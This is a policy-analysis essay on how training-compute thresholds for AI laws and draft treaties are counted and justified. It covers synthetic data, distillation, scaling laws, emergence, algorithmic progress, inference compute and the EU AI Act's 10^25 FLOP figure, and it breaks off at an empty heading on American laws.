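Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which other models generate. The Commission counts the compute used to generate this data unless the data is public. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate any data that could be reused for other models, because such data resembles text written by people and an auditor would struggle to identify it. The Commission exempts public data for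 a similar reason, but the exemption gives developers an odd incentive to publish their data before they train on it.

In distillation, a smaller model learns from a larger "teacher", and counting rules differ on whether to include the compute used to train the teacher. The Commission leaves it out, while *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which proposes a limit of 10^27 FLOP, includes it.

Counting the compute used to generate training data can more than double the figure, as an invented example shows. A company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. It used Llama 3.1 405B to generate one trillion of those tokens and discarded nine drafts for each one it kept, so it generated 10 trillion tokens in all. Generation takes about two operations per parameter per token, which adds another 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The company keeps the data private.

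| Counting rule | What it adds to the new model's own training | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Erben and colleagues | Nothing | 6 × 10^24 |
| European Commission | Generating the text, including rejected drafts | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Training the teacher | 4.4 × 10^25 |

Under a ban on runs above 10^25 FLOP, the company would comply by the first rule and violate the ban by the other two, even though nobody has lied or measured anything badly.

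It isn't obvious whether a treaty should count the teacher's training compute toward a distilled model's total. If it does, a limit of 10^24 would outlaw even a tiny model distilled from one of the many existing models above that level. If it doesn't, developers can use a series of small, legal runs to pass on much of what a very large run achieved. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) takes a middle course, recommending that regulators allow for a compute saving of up to about tenfold when a developer reuses an existing model. But the saving varies, so two governments could easily disagree about how much compute to add.

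### Where a run begins and ends

Reinforcement learning after pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) makes it harder to separate training a model from using it. The model attempts many tasks, and the developer adjusts it based on how well each attempt went. The attempts can take far more compute than the adjustments. For AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, Erben and colleagues estimate about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and 10^11 to learn from it. A rule that counted only the learning would leave out more than 99 per cent of the total. Erben and colleagues would include the self-play, because the program generated the games for its own training and they would be worth much less to another model. Scher and colleagues also include self-play in their definition of a training run.

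Scher and colleagues are the only drafters in Koopmanschap and Barten's review who give a number for post-training, meaning any training after the first stage. They would ban post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of their general limit, and they count all further training of models that existed before the agreement as post-training. Training that would be legal as part of building a new model could therefore be illegal if done on an older one.

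Other rules ignore small additions, but their cutoffs differ. A 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, did not make clear whether fine-tuning (further training on specialised data) counted. Pistillo and Villalobos recommended counting it once it exceeded 15 per cent of the original compute, roughly the point at which they found a statistically significant improvement in performance. Erben and colleagues would normally excuse developers from tracking in detail any compute that adds up to less than 20 per cent of the total. In a run of 10^24 FLOP, that could be up to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, twice what Scher and colleagues would allow for post-training.

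Continuous training causes a different problem, because a developer that keeps updating a model may never finish a run. Suppose the limit is 10^25 FLOP, and a model starts with 8 × 10^24 and adds 5 × 10^23 with each monthly update. If the limit applies to each update separately, no update comes close to it. If all training compute since the start counts, the fifth update takes the model over the limit. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers should notify the regulator when they commit to a training programme that they expect to cross the threshold within a set period. For a ban, negotiators would have to choose the period and decide what happens to a model that reaches the limit.

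Several firms or countries can also share the work of training a model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's legal duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If one firm used 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a second added 2 × 10^24, the second firm's share would be below that third, but the finished model's total would be above 10^25. The AI Office's draft had a separate condition, based on the combined total, to cover such cases.

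Combining finished models can change the count even more. Erben and colleagues consider ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, that a developer combines into a single mixture-of-experts model. They would count 10^25, the largest single contribution, because combining models doesn't necessarily create new abilities. They concede that developers could use this to hide compute but see no evidence that it would become common. The Commission's rule adds up the compute used for all the parts, which would give 10^26. This looks safer for a treaty, since ten laboratories in different countries could otherwise each train a part just below the limit. But inspectors could apply the rule only if they had records from every laboratory involved.

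### How much error to allow

Even with a complete counting rule, two honest estimates will differ. The AI Office's draft accepted approximations that changed the result by less than 5 per cent, as the Frontier Model Forum does. In the final guidelines, the Commission asks for estimates accurate to within 30 per cent overall, partly because companies may have to make them before training is complete. A company that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP and still have met this requirement.

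A treaty would also have to settle who gets the benefit of the doubt. If estimates can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, inspectors enforcing a limit of 10^24 FLOP can be sure of a violation only when they measure more than 2 × 10^24. A developer has to stay below 5 × 10^23 to be safe from a false accusation. Within that fourfold range, each side could honestly believe it was right. With errors of this size, there would be little point in negotiating between limits of 1 × 10^24 and 1.5 × 10^24.

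New methods change what a correctly counted FLOP can achieve, and they will also require revisions to the counting rule. The Commission expects its list of exclusions to change. In the example above, switching rules changed the total sevenfold, so a government that controlled the rule could loosen or tighten a ban without changing the stated limit. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a technical body would propose changes to the definitions, and the United States and China could each veto them.

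## What scaling laws can and cannot say about where to draw the line

Even a perfect counting rule would not give negotiators a reason to choose a threshold of 10^24 FLOP over 10^25. Scaling laws are the natural place to look for one because they are the most precise account available of what extra training compute achieves. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates a model's prediction error to its size, its data and its training compute.

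Researchers call this error the loss. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, averaged over a large amount of text. A loss of 1.85 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 16 per cent. A lower loss is better, but it can't reach zero because nobody could always predict a writer's next word.

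### A smooth curve

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell along a power law as compute increased. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about 11 per cent, regardless of the starting point, as long as the developer divided the compute well between model size and data.

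Kaplan and colleagues' formula for compute is L = (C₀/C)^0.05, where L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. C₀ is the point where the curve, extended far beyond the data, would reach a loss of exactly 1. Although C₀ is derived from measurements, it doesn't give treaty drafters a natural threshold, because its value depends on how the researchers divided text into tokens. The amount of plutonium that sustains a chain reaction doesn't depend on a such a choice of units. Kaplan and colleagues explain that constants like C₀ "do not have a fundamental meaning".

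In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and disagreed with Kaplan and colleagues about how to divide compute between model size and data. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues would have increased both about equally, by a little over three times. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters and less than a quarter of the data. A compute threshold would have treated the two models alike, even though Chinchilla was better on a wide range of tasks and beat Gopher by more than 7 percentage points on MMLU, an exam-style test covering many subjects.

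Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite training data. The fitted values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

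Applying the formula to a compute threshold requires an assumption about how the developer divides compute between parameters and training tokens. The usual rule of thumb from this work is 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes about 6ND operations, so with D = 20N a run uses about 120N² operations. A run of 10^25 FLOP then trains a model of 289 billion parameters on 5.8 trillion tokens. The second term is 0.052 and the third is 0.110, so the loss is 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.110, or about 1.85. The table shows the same calculation for the thresholds on either side, and its last column uses a later set of fitted values.

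| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, original fit | Loss, 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.918 | 1.960 |
| 10^25 | 289 billion | 5.8 trillion | 1.851 | 1.912 |
| 10^26 | 913 billion | 18.3 trillion | 1.804 | 1.880 |

The loss formula does not change behavior at any of these thresholds. In the original fit, every tenfold increase in compute shrinks the second term by 32 per cent and the third by 28 per cent, whether the increase starts from 10^20 or from 10^25. The formula has no equivalent of critical mass, the point at which a chain reaction goes from dying out to growing.

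### How far to trust the curve

The figures in the table are also extrapolations. The largest budget in Hoffmann and colleagues' fixed-compute experiments was 3 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a three-hundredth of 10^24. The researchers noticed that their results curved slightly as models grew, and left that for later work.

The 2024 refit, *Chinchilla Scaling* by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, used 240 data points recovered from a graph in the original paper by reading the position and colour of each dot. Fitting the same formula to these points gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The original team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding the published values made the fit worse still. The refit agrees with the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the original values implied about 70.

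This correction matters a good deal when deriving a threshold from the curve. Under the original values, a training run of 10^26 FLOP reaches a loss of 1.804, but under the refitted values no amount of compute could, because loss cannot fall below 1.817. If a drafter somehow knew that models became dangerous at a loss of 1.88, the original formula would put the threshold at about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP and the refit would put it at 10^26, about thirty times higher, even though both were fitted to much the same data.

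Researchers are still revising the scaling-law formula. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a new one that mostly predicts unseen runs better than Hoffmann's. On the most distant extrapolations, its error was about a sixth of Hoffmann's in one test but only slightly smaller in another. Researchers also have no settled theory for choosing between formulas. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), the reason that loss follows a power law at all "remains unclear".

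The table also assumes that developers want the lowest loss for their compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often train a smaller model on far more data instead, because it will be cheaper to run. Suppose a developer uses 10^25 FLOP to train a model a tenth of the size in the table on ten times the data. By the refitted formula, its loss would be about 1.95, which a balanced run could reach with a sixth of the compute.

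### From loss to ability

Governments worry about specific abilities, which loss doesn't measure directly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose governance team drafted the treaty by Scher and colleagues, accepts that this is a serious obstacle. Its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* describes loss as meaningless until somebody ties it to real abilities.

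In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) consider how hard it would be to tell a model's work from a person's. They assume that a model is at least as competent as the experts it imitates if a skilled judge can't tell them apart. Their example is a chess program that a grandmaster can distinguish from human grandmasters only after 250 moves. Most games end sooner, so the program must play at about grandmaster level.

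The gap between a model's loss and the floor E measures how much evidence each token gives that a machine wrote the text. This evidence adds up, so halving the gap doubles the number of tokens a judge needs to reach the same confidence. At 10^25 FLOP the gap is 0.16 by the original formula, and an ideal judge would be 90 per cent sure after about 11 tokens. People are much worse at this than an ideal judge, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the number of tokens by a "slowdown factor". They then choose a length of text that matters, such as a scientific paper, and work out how much compute would make the gap small enough for the model to pass as human over that length.

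The slowdown factor is largely a guess. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* takes it from an internal poll, with a median of 53 and a range from about 10 (the 15th percentile) to 290 (the 85th). It also estimates that an average scientific paper is 5,600 tokens long. With that length, 90 per cent confidence and Hoffmann's published values, the method gives these requirements:

| Human judge needs | Training compute required (FLOP) |
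|---|---|
| 290 times as many tokens as an ideal judge | about 5 × 10^26 |
| 53 times as many | about 4 × 10^31 |
| 10 times as many | about 5 × 10^36 |

Changing one guess about human readers changes the answer by a factor of ten billion. Using the refitted scaling law would cut the middle figure to about 2 × 10^29. Barnett explained the method in a post, *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, where he said the framework would most likely turn out to be useless for forecasting. His central estimate for AI that would transform the economy was 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP with 2022 methods.

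The method gives a rough upper limit on the compute needed, because a model can be highly capable without resembling a person. A Go program, for example, can play superbly in a way that no human would. Even a precise upper limit would not tell treaty drafters where to set the threshold for a ban, because they need a lower limit, an amount of compute below which a dangerous model is impossible or at least very unlikely.

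### Predicting test scores

Researchers have had more success linking compute to scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Owen (2024) studied models of 36 sizes from 11 families, spanning five powers of ten in compute. Owen used a scaling law to estimate each model's loss, fitted an S-shaped curve relating loss to test scores, and checked how well the curve predicted the scores of larger models left out of the fitting. Predictions across a tenfold increase in compute were off by 6 percentage points for average performance on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied and difficult tasks, and by an average of 18 points for individual tasks.

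The second figure is more relevant to a treaty. The summary of this work in Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) adds that the method needs models that have already made some progress on a task. While all models are still failing, their scores give little clue to when they will start succeeding. This limitation matters even more than the figure, because a treaty to prevent dangerous abilities is mostly concerned with things that no model can do yet.

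Later researchers have tried to make predictions for single tasks more reliable. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, found that the standard power laws for loss couldn't accurately model task performance, so they too predict it in two steps. Forecasters can also make predictions without using compute. One method that has performed well on past data predicts a general ability rating from a model's release date, then converts that rating into a test score.

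Training compute explains only part of the variation in model performance. The largest recent comparison, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It compares training compute with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, while allowing for each model's developer and release period. Compute explained 32 per cent of the variation in performance across all the models, and 80 to 90 per cent among the very best.

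The second figure supports compute thresholds, which mostly target the best models, but it needs careful interpretation. Mertens and colleagues reached it by breaking down the scores of Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the top models in the first and last periods, rather than by comparing many leading models. They had to rely on outside estimates of size and data for large proprietary models, though compute remained the main driver when they dropped those estimates. They also left out reasoning models, which use a lot of extra compute while answering.

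On average, a tenfold increase in compute would raise a score of 50 per cent to about 69 per cent. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, the same increase would raise it only to about 61 per cent. Models from the same developer varied widely in how efficiently they turned compute into test performance, even after Mertens and colleagues allowed for release period. Those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. At that ratio, a run of 10^24 FLOP could match one of 4 × 10^25. Some of this spread probably comes from models that developers had tuned for particular subjects, but a treaty would have to deal with such models too.

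### Whether abilities appear suddenly

A real jump in ability at some amount of compute would be the closest thing AI has to a critical mass. In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported what looked like many such jumps. They called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones didn't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from small models (*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025). *Emergence* (2025) notes that they listed 137 such abilities. In tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic and unscrambling words, models did no better than chance up to a certain size and then improved rapidly. Ganguli and colleagues concluded that dangerous abilities might arrive just as suddenly, according to *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026).

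(Some researchers also use "emergent" for any ability that developers never trained a model to have, as *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out. Such an ability could still develop gradually, so it wouldn't help anyone choose a threshold.)

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps came from the way researchers marked the tests. Suppose a model must give a ten-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right half the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will get the whole answer right about once in a thousand attempts. Its success rate rises to 11 per cent when it gets 80 per cent of digits right, 35 per cent at 90 per cent, and 60 per cent at 95 per cent. Its score therefore stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply, even though the model has improved steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues found that apparent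 jumps disappeared when they used measures that gave partial credit, or better statistics. Progress can also look erratic when there are too few models to compare, and Epoch AI found it much more predictable with a longer series of models.

This explains many of the jumps convincingly, but it doesn't make them harmless. Somebody attacking a computer network may need to get ten steps right in a row, and nine correct steps are worth very little. In that case, all-or-nothing marking is the right way to measure the danger. But such a jump doesn't produce a general threshold, because every dangerous task would have its own, at its own amount of compute. To succeed half the time, a model needs to be 93 per cent reliable at each step of a ten-step attack and 99.3 per cent reliable at each step of a hundred-step one.

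On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, scores seem to start climbing at 10^24 FLOP, exactly the figure that Scher and colleagues chose. Epoch AI found that most models trained with less compute than this barely beat random guessing, while above it scores rose by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. This pattern doesn't by itself justify a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, because the point where scores start to climb depends on how hard the questions are, and a test this difficult can't measure improvements among weak models. On MMLU-Pro, a model trained with about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP was already clearly above chance by early 2023, according to Mertens and colleagues.

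Some researchers still think that models undergo real transitions, like water freezing. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) argues this for small models. The experiments in *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning* were consistent with it but covered too few models to settle it. Even if these researchers are right, a transition in a small model is no reason to put a threshold at 10^24 or 10^25. Nobody has shown that dangerous abilities appear at about the same amount of compute in models built by different developers, which such a threshold would require.

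### Ranking runs by size

Scaling laws support ranking training runs by compute. If two runs use the same methods and the same quality of data, and divide their compute sensibly, the larger one should have the lower loss and will probably do better on a broad set of tests. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer attention, instead of tracking a fixed level of capability. A ranking is enough for some purposes like this one, because a regulator can use it without knowing how dangerous any of the models is.

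To justify a ban, governments need some reason to think that danger begins near the threshold, and scaling laws provide only a ranking. They also assume that algorithms and data stay fixed, but both are improving quickly. MIRI thinks scaling laws might start to give reliable predictions if an agreement stopped this progress, but governments would have to choose the first limit before they had that evidence.

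## How better algorithms and inference compute change what a threshold means

A limit of 10^24 FLOP permits more capable models every year, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training compute. This improvement in methods and data is called algorithmic progress. Effective compute expresses it as a quantity: the compute a run would have needed to perform as well using the methods of some base year. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, then after t years

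effective compute = T × g^t

where T is the number of operations the run actually used.

Suppose g is 3 and a treaty bans runs above 10^24 FLOP. A year after the treaty is signed, a run at the limit can do what would have taken 3 × 10^24 FLOP at signing, and after two years it can do what would have taken 9 × 10^24. After about 25 months the figure reaches 10^25, so the treaty then allows what a limit ten times higher would have allowed at the start.

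The same formula shows that the compute needed to match a fixed level of performance falls to T/g^t. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 and would take only about 1,000 in 2024. The same progress weakens the 16-chip limit on unmonitored clusters in the draft by Scher and colleagues. After two years of progress at this rate, those chips could match the performance of their original two-year, 10^24 FLOP run in 81 days.

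Negotiators could try to write the limit in effective compute, so that it would tighten as methods improve. Heim and Koessler advised regulators against using the measure for now. Effective compute can't be calculated until somebody chooses a performance test to define it, developers can't know it reliably before training, and checking it may require access to their proprietary methods. Two governments would also have to agree on g, about which researchers disagree.

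### Estimates of g

The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on predicting standard collections of text. They then modified Hoffmann's formula for loss so that each parameter and each training token became more valuable every year at a constant rate. By fitting those rates to the data, they estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, which makes g about 2.7. Their 95 per cent confidence interval was roughly 5 to 14 months, or a g between 1.8 and 5.3.

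That estimate covers only pretraining and ends before reasoning models appeared. Later estimates that include some post-training are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single capability scale. To separate the effects of compute and better methods, they looked at families of Llama models that Meta had trained with the same recipe at different sizes. Their central estimate of g was 6, but the result depended heavily on the family. Two families gave 4 and 5, while Llama 3.1 gave 20, and the full range was 1 to 50.

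On their scale, the best models were improving by 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With training compute held constant, better methods alone might still add about 0.3 units a year, so a ban on larger runs might have removed a little under half of the improvement. The uncertainty is again wide, from 0.1 to 0.5 units.

The highest prominent estimate comes from Aaron Scher, who helped draft the treaty with the 10^24 limit. In *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a forum post from December 2025, he took a series of capability levels and tracked the smallest training run that had reached each one. The median across levels was a 16-fold fall in compute per year, and a weighted average gave almost 60-fold. Individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and one commenter thought this showed the method was unreliable. The commenter also suspected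 that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. When Scher removed them, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter withdrew the objection about the two models and agreed that 3-fold a year was too low for what Scher was measuring. Scher's overall guess was 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

Anson Ho, lead author on both earlier papers, surveyed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026. His best guess was 10, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50, and he said his guess might change from day to day.

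| Estimate | g | Time for a 10^24 run to be worth 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | about 3 | 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 15 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10 | 12 months |
| Scher, median | 16 | 10 months |
| Scher, weighted average | about 60 | 7 months |

Some recent estimates are lower. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gets about 3 from the falling price of running models, after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates and gets about 2.5. But the last two mainly concern the cost of using a model, which can fall at a different rate from the cost of training one.

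### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Scher measured catch-up, which is how quickly developers learn to reproduce an existing ability with less compute. Progress at the frontier is the extent to which better methods help developers reach abilities that no model has had. Catch-up can be faster because developers know the goal is possible and can train on the output of a model that has already reached it.

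Measures of algorithmic progress differ widely in data from Mertens and colleagues. Between early 2023 and late 2024, methods shared across the industry made training about 7.5 times as efficient, a gain of between 3 and 4 times a year. Over roughly the same period, the least training compute that any major developer used to reach a fixed, fairly low score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold. When smaller developers are included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. The smallest successful run reflects a particular company's skill and tuning for the test, as well as shared progress.

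In a treaty, catch-up matters most for abilities that existing models already have, because anyone can try to reproduce them below the limit. The frontier rate matters more for dangers that no model yet poses. It is harder to measure because it depends on how well old methods would have performed in very large runs that nobody carried out.

Better data may explain much of the progress that people attribute to algorithms. Epoch AI's survey compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. At a g of 10, the newer model's methods should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are not that different. Developers have meanwhile replaced raw web pages with filtered text and synthetic examples aimed at the tasks they care about. Ho thinks this change accounts for most of the gain, though he isn't sure the numbers support that.

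The size of a training run also affects how much it gains from a new method. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed modern improvements from small models and measured how much more compute they then needed. The improvements tested this way together gave less than a tenfold gain. They also compared the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with the older LSTM design. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach one level of loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower loss, which takes a larger run. When they extrapolated to the compute levels of 2023, the move to transformers and Hoffmann's better division of compute explained 88 per cent of the gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale.

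If this is right, a single g is the wrong model, because the same discovery raises efficiency more in a large run than in a small one. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that doubles efficiency at 10^15 FLOP and multiplies it by 1,000 at 10^25. Some of the progress that researchers measured while runs were growing would stop once a treaty capped run size, and a limit would lose its meaning more slowly than the table suggests. But the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the extrapolation covers another five powers of ten. Better data might also help small runs as much as large ones. Negotiators can't rely on a cap alone to slow this loss of meaning, and Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on algorithms.

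### More ability from the same pretraining

A developer can also improve a model after pretraining. Epoch AI's survey cites earlier work that found individual post-training techniques usually improved a model as much as using 5 to 30 times more training compute would. Training models to reason step by step gave roughly a tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests.

In 2024 Heim and Koessler expected such gains to be limited, with post-training unlikely to let a model skip several generations of growth in compute, partly because some techniques work better on larger models. They suggested that a regulator could allow for future techniques with a safety margin of about tenfold. GPT-5 showed that post-training can at least put a model ahead of one trained with more compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because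 it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 was still about a year's progress ahead of GPT-4.5 on the scale built by Ho and colleagues.

Distillation can save even more. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher model's capabilities and took 3 per cent of the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation requires a teacher that has already been trained, so it is better at spreading an ability than at creating a new one. Under a ban that leaves existing large models in use, many models could still serve as teachers.

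Inference compute, the compute spent running a finished model, is a bigger problem for a training threshold because it is spent after counting stops. A model can use more of it by reasoning for longer or by making many attempts and choosing the best. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) offers a rule of thumb based on earlier studies that each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about a 10^0.7-fold (roughly fivefold) increase in pretraining compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and then gives it 10,000 times the usual inference compute, which is four tenfold increases. The model would perform like one trained with 10^2.8 times as much compute, or about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. The studies' values for the exponent range from 0.5 to 1, which would put the equivalent training compute between 10^26 and 10^28 FLOP.

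Ord recognises that this conversion has limits. Many techniques reach a plateau where extra inference stops helping. Raising the plateau takes research, but the plateaus have been rising quickly. OpenAI showed its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. Extra inference also helps most when somebody can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, or when the task has many steps. This second limit offers little reassurance to a government worried about attacks on computer networks, since an attacker can often tell whether an attempt has worked.

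Cost is another limit, because the user pays for the extra compute on every task, whereas a developer pays for training once. *The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, MIRI, 2026) suggests that dangerous amounts of inference might be possible only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor. This may hold for running many copies of a model, but probably not for a few important tasks. A model with 91 billion parameters, about the size that 10^24 FLOP would train, needs roughly 1.8 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens. Ten thousand attempts need 1.8 × 10^18 operations, which 16 H100s could do in two minutes at full speed, or 20 minutes at a tenth of that speed.

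A training threshold applies to a model, but a threshold that also counted inference would depend on how someone used the model that day. Ord considers a second, lower threshold for models trained to benefit from long reasoning, but notes that it would be more complicated and harder to apply. Rival states would probably find it no easier to monitor each other's use directly. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference and found none adequate against a capable state running its own models.

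If developers instead spend the extra inference during training, for example to generate practice data, a good counting rule can include it. Ord wrote when reports suggested that larger pretraining runs were bringing only modest gains and that developers might stop scaling them up. That now looks too strong as a general account, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth in training compute for the largest models at about fivefold a year. But his argument depends only on inference being able to make up for a smaller training run.

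### Hooker's critique and the replies

Before reasoning models appeared, Sara Hooker criticized compute thresholds on broader grounds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, which develops language models and so has an interest in how governments regulate them. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper based on her essay, proposed thresholds that change over time, clearer rules for counting FLOP, and other ways of choosing which models to examine.

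Defenders of thresholds mostly accept that compute is a poor measure of risk, but argue that it still helps identify which models need scrutiny. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the most advanced language models have consistently been trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in those models first. Writing two months before Hooker, Heim and Koessler called it misguided to argue over whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds, because regulators can use compute to decide which models to test.

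Mertens and colleagues found that compute explained most of the performance of the very best models in their data, which supports this defence. GPT-5 counts only partly against it, because a threshold some way below the largest runs can still catch a leading model that used less compute than its predecessor. The replies make a fairly convincing case for keeping a filter like the EU's.

They help much less with a ban, because officials can later designate a dangerous model that a filter missed, but under a ban anything below the limit is legal to train. MIRI cites Hooker among its sources on the weaknesses of FLOP thresholds but still wants a threshold. It proposes setting the limit well below today's leading models, and admits this is a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement starts. Hooker's point about prediction applies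 directly to that gamble.

### Plutonium has a floor

Better bomb designs also cut the plutonium a weapon needs by a factor of about six, from the Nagasaki bomb to Cochran and Paine's lowest estimate of 1 kilogram. Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given ability by the same factor in about 20 months if g is 3, and in about nine months if g is 10.

The plutonium figure could also fall only so far, because below some mass no design produces a nuclear explosion. Weapon designers had known since about 1951 that small amounts were enough. If the IAEA had adopted 1 kilogram in 1994, it would have had little reason to expect another sixfold cut. A negotiator who distrusted the other side's designers could therefore ask for a figure near the minimum and expect it to last.

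Training a dangerous model must take some minimum amount of compute too, but nobody knows what it is or whether current methods are close to it. Barnett thinks that if progress continued until a single consumer graphics chip was enough to train one, governments would probably be unable to control AI through compute at all. He also classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, so if a published discovery makes a limit too high, withdrawing the discovery won't make the limit effective again.

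## The reasons given for the numbers in laws and draft treaties

No one knows the minimum compute needed to train a dangerous model, so the people who write thresholds into laws and draft treaties have given other reasons for them, from a regulator's shortage of staff to the fear of human extinction.

### The EU's 10^25

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. Erben and colleagues think legislators probably picked that figure to cover the most advanced models of the time.

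A rough calculation supports this. GPT-4 was the leading model when negotiators settled the Act in December 2023, and OpenAI reportedly trained it on about 25,000 A100 chips. Over two to four months at 20 to 60 per cent utilisation, those chips would have performed between 8 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

A threshold meant to identify the most advanced models has to rise as those models grow. Article 51 of the EU AI Act (ai-act-law.eu) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art". A model trained with 10^25 FLOP stops being one of the most advanced as competitors train larger ones, even though it is no safer than before.

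Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26 in 2025 mainly because they were worried about the regulator's workload. Even this practical argument depended on an uncertain forecast. They estimated how many models would have passed 10^25 by three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their estimates ranged eightyfold, from 25 to 2,007. A small office could perhaps examine 25 models properly, but not 2,007.

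They also recognised that algorithmic progress is a reason to lower the threshold, but they would do so only as a last resort, because a lower threshold would cover many older models. Raising it would not help for long, because at the current rate the largest runs get ten times bigger in about a year and a half.

France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, but in April 2026 Bertuzzi still saw a risk that the rules would become enforceable that August with the 2023 figure still in place.

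### American laws and orders

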